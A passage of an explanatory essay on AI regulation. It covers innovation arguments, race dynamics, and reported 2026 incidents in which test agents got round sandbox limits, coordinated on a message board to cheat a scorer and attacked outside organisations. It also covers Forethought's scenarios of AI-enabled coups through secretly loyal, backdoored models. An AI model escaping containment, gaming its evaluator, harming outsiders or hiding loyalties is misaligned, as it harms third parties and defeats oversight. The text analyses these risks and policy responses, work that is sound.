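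Vance's hopes centre on workers. He expected AI to make Americans more productive, raise their wages and improve their healthcare, and never to replace human beings. He compared the opportunity to the steam engine and warned that the new industrial revolution would not happen if over-regulation stopped innovators from taking risks. As evidence, he said that over half of the roughly $700 billion the world might spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States, and he credited the country's open regulatory environment. But the United States also has deep capital markets, leading universities and the largest technology companies, and he did not separate their effects from those of light regulation.

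Vance argued in his speech that regulation would suppress beneficial AI, but he accepted some government power over the technology. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and keep them from hostile governments, and he listed national security among AI's benefits. He expressed fear only of foreign governments.

Thierer objects to his own government's control as well. His June 2026 R Street Institute paper, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies and to reports that Trump officials had discussed taking stakes in them. Thierer expects competition to bring steady improvement. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so many firms try different ones and customers show which are worth keeping. If the government part-owned the firms, officials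 would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer supports this argument with the history of government control over earlier communications technologies.

In that article, he criticizes ownership and central control, in both hard and soft forms. He names "generally applicable regulations" as one of the more sensible ways to deal with concerns about AI. A reader could agree with the whole article and still support California's law.

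### When delay costs lives

A stronger version of the argument is about deaths rather than lost income. If AI would save 100,000 lives a year, to take another invented figure, a rule that delayed it by six months would lead to 50,000 more deaths. Law & Liberty's essay extends this reasoning to safety itself. AI might help with dangers such as climate change and asteroids, so slowing it down would leave people exposed to them for longer, and a cautious rule could then cause more deaths than it prevents.

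The calculation requires an estimate of how much AI adds to what people would achieve without it. Law & Liberty's essay claims that AI was crucial in every aspect of the response to Covid, from discovering vaccines to keeping people productive at home. It doesn't estimate how many lives this saved, and working from home depended at least as much on broadband and video calls. Casado (2024) gives better examples in *a16z partner Martin Casado*: cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. But road law and medical-device law already govern those systems, and a frontier safety statute would affect them only if they relied on a frontier model.

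Faster research also has to lead to faster treatment. Suppose AI shortens the search for a new drug from four years to one, while clinical trials still take six. Patients would get the drug after seven years instead of ten, a large gain. A rule that delayed the AI model by three months would delay the drug by at most three months, and not at all if an earlier model could do the same work.

Some rules would delay AI far more than others. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts after the incident, so it doesn't delay any release. A licensing agency could take months to approve a release or refuse it altogether, and a ban could last indefinitely. The argument about lost lives is therefore strongest against a long pause, such as the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders proposed in 2026. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* calls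 that proposal disastrous for humanity and compares it to halting electricity in 1889 because exposed wires were killing linemen. Electricity later became one of the most heavily regulated industries and still reached almost every home in rich countries, so the comparison supports the case against a halt but not the case against regulation.

Some of the delay would happen without regulation. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, though no frontier law required it to wait. If a rule only requires what a careful company would do by choice, it adds little beyond paperwork for that company, although it may slow down less careful ones.

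The Mythos case also bears on Casado's proposal to make new rules only for marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. In December 2024 he thought the evidence for such risk was still largely hypothetical. By May 2026 Reason was reporting that Mythos was so good at exploiting security holes that Anthropic would work with the government to help prevent cyberattacks. The Reason article opposes slowing AI through regulation, but its report on Mythos is evidence of a marginal risk.

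### Replies in principle

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites an article in which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the choice between digital regulation and innovation a false one. It may be false partly because rules can create demand. A hospital that cannot tell a reliable diagnostic system from a dangerous one may buy neither, and a test it trusts would help the better developer make a sale. Vance accepted a version of this argument in Paris when he said that trust between countries required international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. But the effect depends on testing what buyers care about, and a hospital would learn almost nothing about whether a model can read an X-ray from a published plan for preventing mass-casualty incidents.

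A second reply is that liability, which Thierer and Law & Liberty's essay both prefer to permission in advance, could also suppress useful products. The essay warns that a vague safety standard would deter research because companies could not predict what regulators would forbid. Lawsuits could create the same uncertainty. If a court decides only after an accident what reasonable care required, a cautious start-up may abandon a product that a clear rule would have let it sell. Liability can also be too weak a deterrent, since a company can lose no more than it owns. Clear rules reduce the uncertainty only if following them gives a company some protection in court. Otherwise it has to pay for compliance and still worry about being sued.

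The most concrete reply is that frontier safety laws apply to very few companies. California's law has revenue and computing thresholds, so it places no duties on a five-person company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model. The fixed-cost argument therefore does not apply to that law, and regulatory capture is harder to allege when the law burdens the largest firms and leaves their smaller rivals alone. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because delaying a large developer's model delays every product that depends on it.

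Laws that regulate AI by its use apply much more widely. The high-risk duties in the European Union's AI Act will apply to a small firm that sells software for sorting job applicants, though with some concessions for its size. In the United States, the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* objects that states are replacing targeted law with "broad compliance duties". The claim that regulation imposes fixed costs and leads firms to abandon experiments is much more plausible for these laws than for the frontier statutes.

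## The argument that private AI is the nearer danger

People who want stricter rules for AI companies can accept that the rules will delay some useful products. They think going without the rules would be worse, because competition for customers and investors will lead the companies building today's most capable models to take too few precautions.

### The externality and the race

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model. The model has a small chance of causing an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion and bankrupt the company. A precaution would lower that chance by 0.4 percentage points. This is worth $40 billion to the world but only $2 billion to the company's owners, who cannot lose more than their $500 billion. If the precaution costs $5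 billion, the owners are better off skipping it.

Competition can stop companies from taking even precautions that would pay for themselves. Suppose two such companies could each take a cheaper precaution, delaying a release by three months. An accident at either company would ruin both, perhaps because the public would turn against the whole industry. Each company's precaution is therefore worth $2 billion to each company. If both wait, each loses $1 billion in sales. If only one waits, it loses $6 billion, of which $5 billion goes to its rival.

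| Invented figures, in $ billion | Second company waits | Second company releases now |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | Each gains 3 | First loses 4, second gains 7 |
| First company releases now | First gains 7, second loses 4 | Neither gains anything |

Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. So both release now and gain nothing, although each would have gained $3 billion if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses that term for the AI companies.

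Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of this account of his own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that commercial pressure can set off a "race to the bottom" that increases the dangers of AI. Karpf agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and expects the worst outcomes if a few unconstrained companies keep competing for market share and investors' money. He adds that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

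The table leaves out two things that could help. First, employees and customers may prefer a careful company. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", though his example comes from his own hiring. Second, companies face the same choice with every new model, so each could keep waiting for as long as the other does. But each would need a way to check on the other, and Amodei says some agreements to slow down would be legally difficult without the government's support.

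### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a many-step task by itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions, got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to try to cheat on the test. They took a limited amount of private data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

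*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside inquiry by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from the research group Redwood Research. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason the agents gave was that they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

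OpenAI found that the agents had misunderstood its scorer, so days of attacks did not improve their results. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The breach also exposed human failures. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. OpenAI already used a monitoring system on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. It says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

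METR took no payment for its inquiry, but its agreement with OpenAI left the company's safeguards and its response to the attack out of scope. The explanation for OpenAI's late reaction therefore comes from OpenAI. Neither METR's account nor OpenAI's establishes that competition caused the delay, although OpenAI did skip a precaution it already had, as one would expect from the externality argument.

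After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

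Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but changed its view after further study. It found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. When researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked them. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30 percent of the time.

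The assessment also found a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents the model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with broader access than it had at OpenAI. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry.

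In all these events, models took harmful actions that nobody had directed, so they were losses of control in a limited sense. The victims were outsiders with no share in the companies' profits, which fits the externality argument closely. None was a catastrophe. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Because it injured nobody, it would fall outside the loss-of-control category in California's reporting law.

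The tests reveal a limited amount about ordinary use, because the companies had asked the models to attack things and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in a test of this kind. But companies have to test what a model can do before they release it, so they will keep running powerful models with weaker safeguards. A law that required testing without also requiring secure containment could leave this danger in place.

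Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage on that scale would still be far from existential. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

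### The pauses

Both companies then stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI said the security work had caused significant costs and delays.

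Anthropic then paused some of its own work, becoming the second of the leading AI companies to disclose a pause, according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute had already reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

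These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever pauses unless its rivals do. Anthropic had also slowed some work before the public incidents. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. But the reason for the freeze supports a more moderate version of the argument. Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automatic checks.

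Anthropic also tested whether flawed training could lead to worse behaviour. It trained a model on 80 tasks that let models earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than both the version from before this training and Anthropic's public models. The result suggests that rushing training can make a model more dangerous, as well as leaving less time to test it. Anthropic does not think cheating during training is the only cause of misalignment.

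A pause at one company also does not slow its rivals. Anthropic distinguishes a company choosing safety over speed in its own work from preventing a race to the bottom across the industry, which it says requires governments and companies to coordinate in ways outsiders can verify.

### Proposals to slow down or stop

In an employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, the first signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the tools to exist in case they were needed, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By the next day the letter had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also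 endorsed the aim, but placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down now. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he was worried by recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round of research. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study today's models. His plan has three parts:

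- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways of verifying that each side complies.

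With the outside evaluators, each company could learn whether the others were keeping their promises, which addresses the problem of trust in the prisoner's dilemma. But the evaluators would not stop a company from openly deciding to go faster, so in November Amodei's second essay proposed legislation covering risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and the pace of development. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

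thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of these ideas but doubts that they are strong enough. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little, and the evaluators have so far not received the full access that the companies promised. Karpf's objection is to the person making the proposal. He does not think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the leadership of the company that is ahead. That is a reason for lawmakers to examine Amodei's plan closely, but it does not apply to a law that binds Anthropic as strictly as its rivals. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

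The proposals depend on governments that may not want to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September plan, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries have since made some progress, including a new channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay. But sharing information about accidents is much easier than agreeing to limit a technology that both governments want for military advantage.

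Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international ban on superintelligence, or AI vastly more capable than people. He argues in Persuasion that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, so it would be dangerous whoever built it. Under his proposal, each country would ban it at home and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence sharing against anyone who tried to build it. Miotti thinks this is enforceable because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and satellites can see the data centres that use them. The campaign group Pause AI also wants a treaty and says China would have to sign it, in a statement quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

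Miotti compares his plan with the control of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, but several governments have built nuclear arsenals since then. A similar outcome for AI would stop most companies from building superintelligence but leave a few states able to, the outcome that people who fear state-controlled AI want to avoid. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and chips could soon make large data centres unnecessary. Inspectors would then have to watch many more people, and the surveillance that Howard feared would become harder to prevent.

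### Putting the state in charge

Others on this side want the government to control the most powerful AI, or expect it to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the security case in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He thinks superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage and that no start-up could protect the technology from Chinese spies. He also thinks a company's chief executive should not command something that powerful, partly because the executive might use it to overthrow the government. The government takeover of AI that he forecasts, which Tabarrok disputes, would probably work through the companies, much as the Pentagon works with its weapons suppliers.

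The events of 2026 support his doubts about companies' security but give little reason to think the government's is better. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A government project might end the commercial race inside the United States, but it would give China more reason to speed up its own project. Government control could also weaken outside scrutiny, since METR's researchers could not publish a report on a classified laboratory without official permission.

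The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership of AI because he distrusts its present owners. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control. Ackerman cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and asks why people who believe this keep building it. In a follow-up three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says the owners should receive nothing. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

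A draft bill that Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Ackerman complains that this permits harm to up to 50 people, which is misleading because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. Taking the companies without payment would also face a serious legal obstacle, since the American constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

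Ackerman objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, yet the law he wants to use would give the president more power over that industry. Public ownership would help only if the public could control what the military and intelligence agencies did with the models. Buying a share of a company, as some politicians propose, would not settle who directs the officials either.

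### Can the public control a state better than a company?

Supporters of public control argue that governments are less dangerous than AI companies because voters can remove a government and courts can stop it from breaking the law, whereas the public cannot vote out the head of an AI company. Even when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was back within days.

The point about elections has some merit. The Democratic victories of November 2026 led to a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, so voters have already affected AI law. But voters can judge only what they know about, and governments can keep military programmes secret for longer than a term in office. A seizure of power could also be over before the next election. People in other countries have no vote, though an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Companies face the weaker but faster pressures of customers leaving and employees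 resigning, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in 2026.

The courts are a less convincing reason to prefer the state, because people can sue companies too, often more easily. American governments are immune from many lawsuits unless they consent to them, and they can ask judges to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Judges do sometimes restrain presidents. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, and he gave them back. But such a ruling works only if the executive obeys it, while the police can eventually enforce a ruling against a company that ignores it.

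Neither answer applies to a state without free elections or independent courts. In China, private ownership offers little protection, since the ruling party can direct companies as well as its own agencies. Many supporters of tighter regulation accept this. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI, and Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because an authoritarian government might develop powerful AI first.

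That is a problem for anyone who wants to slow down American companies, but its size depends on the rule. Astral Codex Ten starts from the premise that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and estimates that the specific safety rules campaigners want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. The estimate is rough and does not cover a long pause by only one side. A pause that included China would avoid the problem if inspectors could detect cheating.

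Misaligned AI is dangerous whoever owns it. If an army had run OpenAI's tests with the same models and the same weak containment, its agents might have attacked Hugging Face too. This undermines the idea that preventing tyranny would be enough to make AI safe. It also means that misalignment by itself gives no reason to fear companies more than governments. Companies are the nearer danger from misalignment because they are training the most capable models now, and that would change if a government took over the work.

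## The argument that concentrated control is the danger, public or private

AI that does exactly what it is told can still be dangerous if the person giving the orders wants to seize power. Some researchers therefore care more about how few people control very powerful AI than about whether a government or a company holds it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this view in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Their argument starts from the premise that rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. AI that could do all of their jobs would let a ruler manage without them.

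Ordinary coups show how much that cooperation matters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it tends to come true, so a few battalions can be enough. But the plotters still have to govern afterwards. In Ghana, one military government became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. A government with an AI workforce could ignore that kind of pressure.

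Forethought's argument is about future AI that would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and would control robots that could replace soldiers. In April 2025 the three researchers wrote that many of their colleagues and many industry leaders thought this plausible within 5 or 10 years. They want precautions in place before such AI exists, because a leader who already controlled it would be much harder to restrain.

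### Three ways to remove the human check

The simplest way to concentrate control through AI is for an institution to deploy systems that openly obey its leader. Forethought calls this singular loyalty, and it can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army facing a hostile rival hurries to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Leaders will usually want obedient systems, and a better rule than obedience is hard to write. An AI that judges orders for itself might refuse a lawful one during a war, or have to take sides when a president and a court disagree about the law.

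AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army or ministry that bought it while working for somebody else. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought considered such deceptions basic and easy to discover, and thought that hiding a loyalty in a major model would take so much technical work that colleagues would notice. It expects this to change once AI does most AI research. A chief executive could then have AI do this work, and that AI could build the same loyalty into the next generation of models. Detection methods would improve too, but outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking.

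Finally, only a few people could have access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and the first to automate its research may pull far ahead. Inside each company, fewer people may have full access as models become more dangerous and as AI replaces the researchers who now need that access. Howard had a similar worry about who keeps the full models, and in both accounts caution is one reason access narrows. When Anthropic held back Mythos in 2026, it kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it also left one company to decide who else could use it.

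Singular and secret loyalties matter most once armies and governments depend on AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous earlier, because whoever had it could design new weapons or hack into existing ones. It would also make both kinds of loyalty easier to create. A president could ask an AI adviser how to get obedient robots past the legislature, and an executive could ask one how to hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors.

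### A president and a chief executive

In one scenario in Forethought's report, a head of state cites national security to move all frontier AI development into a new government agency and gets sole access to its best systems. The systems help his party win landslide elections with carefully targeted messages, monitor the population, and find legal grounds for prosecuting his opponents. They also carry out a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, which he blames on a foreign power and uses to claim emergency powers. He then dissolves the legislature, and nobody can stop him.

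Robot soldiers would give a president a faster route to a coup. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the constitution, so they would be unlikely to help a president carry one out. But he thinks current law might allow the army to programme its robots to obey the commander-in-chief.

The head of an AI company has no army, but he starts with control of the AI. In Forethought's account, he replaces his staff with AI that obeys him and orders it to make the next models secretly loyal to him. Those models pass the army's tests and help design its weapons, which inherit the loyalty. He can then order the weapons to act at any time. Davidson thinks 10 percent of the army's systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis.

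The company might not need the army. In another scenario, its AI invents years' worth of new technology in months, and the company builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build a swarm of tiny drones to disable the country's military and political leaders.

| | Head of state | Head of an AI company |
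|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Lawful command of soldiers and police | Control of highly capable AI |
| Still needs | Control of highly capable AI | Control of weapons |
| Makes AI loyal through | Orders and purchasing rules, mostly in public | Hidden training, passed from one model to the next |
| Main obstacle | Courts, legislators, officials and voters who can see what is happening | Anyone who discovers the hidden loyalty, even years later |

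Davidson sees advantages on both sides. The company executive has exclusive access by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in the companies to get it. But the executive has to act in secret, while the president can do everything openly and claim legal authority at each step. If the executive hid a loyalty in a model, a researcher might invent a new test five years later, run it on a stored copy and expose him. An army also uses hundreds of systems, many of them specialised, and it might be impossible to make them all secretly loyal to one company while contractors were reviewing the designs.

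Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that the executive faces another obstacle, because someone who can build a model that hides its loyalty from the world should worry that it is hiding a different loyalty from him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could check the model with tests it had never trained the model to pass. He did agree that an executive seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to push his AI into the army, and that this offers some hope.

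The two paths meet when one person controls both the AI and the weapons. Forethought illustrates this with Prometheus, a fictional American project set in 2030, in which the government puts all frontier development under a single director. He replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him, then makes every later system secretly loyal to him, including those the army adopts. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and the director declares himself head of state. He is a public official using a company executive's method, and it works partly because the government has put all the research in one place, so no rival laboratory knows enough to check his systems.

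### Who is most likely to try

Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely coup plotters. It doesn't rank the three, but it thinks company executives are the most likely to use secret loyalties. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, which he called "very made up", and gave a similar figure for AI itself taking over. He explained the estimate by imagining two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40 percent, which multiply to 16 percent. He added that the total might be higher because either a president or a company could make the attempt. The estimate is too rough to compare the risk from a president with the risk from a company. He thinks China and Russia are at much greater risk because their leaders have already removed most of the checks a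 plotter would face.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, does rank the possible culprits. From most to least worrying, they are:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state.
2. Democracies that compete in AI. They have safeguards against turning soldiers and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round them.
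3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres. They could seize the machines and run powerful AI on them, but could not develop frontier models.
4. AI companies, which have the models and the expertise, and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

Three of the four groups are governments, so the list supports the claim that the state is the danger, at least for seizing power. Amodei admits it is awkward to call AI companies a risk when he runs one. His criteria help explain why they come last. He looks for access to AI, political power and a history of repression, and companies have little of the last two. He also gives a separate reason, that most of what a company would have to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. That is true of stockpiling drones, but it is less reassuring about secret loyalties, which a company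 could spread by selling ordinary products to the army.

The ranking also treats governments and companies as separate holders, though they often aren't separate. China's rulers can direct Chinese companies, and soft nationalisation could give an American president more of that power. Amodei himself wants people to watch the ties between AI companies and governments as well as the companies themselves.

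A coup in one country would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. But Forethought argues that rapid progress could give the leading country extreme dominance over all the others, so whoever seized power there might go on to control the world. Davidson thinks a coup would make such dominance more likely. American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, and many powerful Americans value trade and allies. A dictator could override them and force the companies to charge foreigners extortionate prices.

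Amodei also describes a world divided among several AI powers, none of which can defeat the others, and each of which represses its own people so effectively that they can never rebel. This would require only that rulers had powerful AI and their populations did not, so a balance of power between countries would not prevent it.

### Technology that favours defence

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up inventions that protect people without handing more power to a central authority. He calls this approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc.

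He thinks the two aims support each other. Small communities can stay independent where defence is easy, as they have in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, people either fight until the strongest party rules or accept a protector who never gives up power. His main illustration is an imaginary pandemic in 2042, in which sequencing identifies the virus quickly, pocket devices detect it in the air, and filters in buildings slow its spread. The outbreak dies out when 60 percent of people follow simple advice about masks and staying at home.

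Buterin shares Tabarrok's fear that central authorities can cause the disasters they are supposed to prevent. He points to Covid, which he says may have come from virus research that several governments funded. Scientists still dispute that origin. He also thinks armies are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that any government's safety rules will by default exempt its own army and the companies that work closely with it. The European Union's AI Act exempts military uses, which fits his prediction.

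Buterin still supports some regulation, but he worries that most rules fit only current technology. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent model for about $6 million. Buterin prefers liability, which needs no such threshold, though he concedes that lawsuits cannot restrain armies. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it.

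If liability were not enough, Buterin would build a way to pause AI into industrial chips. Each chip would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, and would stop working if any of the three refused. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two during a critical period. The signatures would authorise every chip or none, so the three bodies could not exempt their allies from a shutdown. They could still threaten to stop every chip, which would give them a great deal of power even though the scheme is meant to avoid central control. The scheme would also fail if an army could make or buy chips that did not need the signatures.

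Amodei has less faith in defence, at least against disease, because a pathogen can spread faster than people can organise a response. He supports research on air purification and faster vaccines but expects them to give only limited protection. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defenders with good AI might keep up with attackers. Neither kind of defence would do much against a government that already controlled an army of drones.

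### Rules for both kinds of holder

Forethought wants rules that would restrain both presidents and executives, including rules on where armies get their AI. It says an army should use several suppliers, and those suppliers should rely on AI from different companies. If five drone makers designed their products with the same model, and that model had a hidden loyalty, all five could end up building the loyalty into their drones. Davidson thinks two independent AI companies would provide much of the benefit. Each could examine the other's models, and one company's AI could operate a robot while the other's could shut it down.

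Sharing access would also prevent one person from gaining an overwhelming advantage, but some abilities are too dangerous to publish. Forethought would therefore share different abilities with different people:

- Developers should make skill in strategy and persuasion public where possible, so that a president's opponents have advice as good as the president's.
- Hacking ability should go first to the people who protect critical systems, with several parties monitoring how they use it.
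- Employees and outside auditors should be able to use the best AI for AI research, so that they can detect anything an executive has hidden.
- Few people should have access to AI that can design weapons. Companies should not use it for that purpose without government supervision, and several separate government bodies should oversee the work.

Forethought wants auditors checking for secret loyalties to see a model's training data and internal workings, and ideally the code, because a company could train the model to hide a loyalty when questioned. Companies should divide the work between teams so that nobody can both insert a loyalty and approve the result. They should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places to reveal any later tampering. All these controls would have to apply to the most senior executives, who are best placed to demand exceptions.

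Forethought proposes that no single person in government should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Many officers could each control a small group of machines, or orders could require approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto them. More tentatively, it suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any rebellion. Forethought also wants to stop governments from using AI to benefit a political party.

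Amodei would ban democracies from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. He doubts existing law is enough, because the American constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places, and AI could now infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He supports new civil-liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. It hopes that other powerful people would resist, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. This is plausible for a chief executive who faces auditors, regulators and military customers, but less so for a president who has already filled the courts and the legislature with supporters.

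Most of the protections need legal force, and Forethought asks governments to impose them on AI companies through regulation, legislation and purchasing contracts. Its argument therefore supports stronger rules for companies than the American states now have, together with new limits on the government. The report also advises against a single national AI project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks. Davidson told AXRP that a very well designed project could still be safer than the present situation, in which little constrains the companies, but he would prefer several companies under careful regulation.

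### AI that refuses unlawful orders

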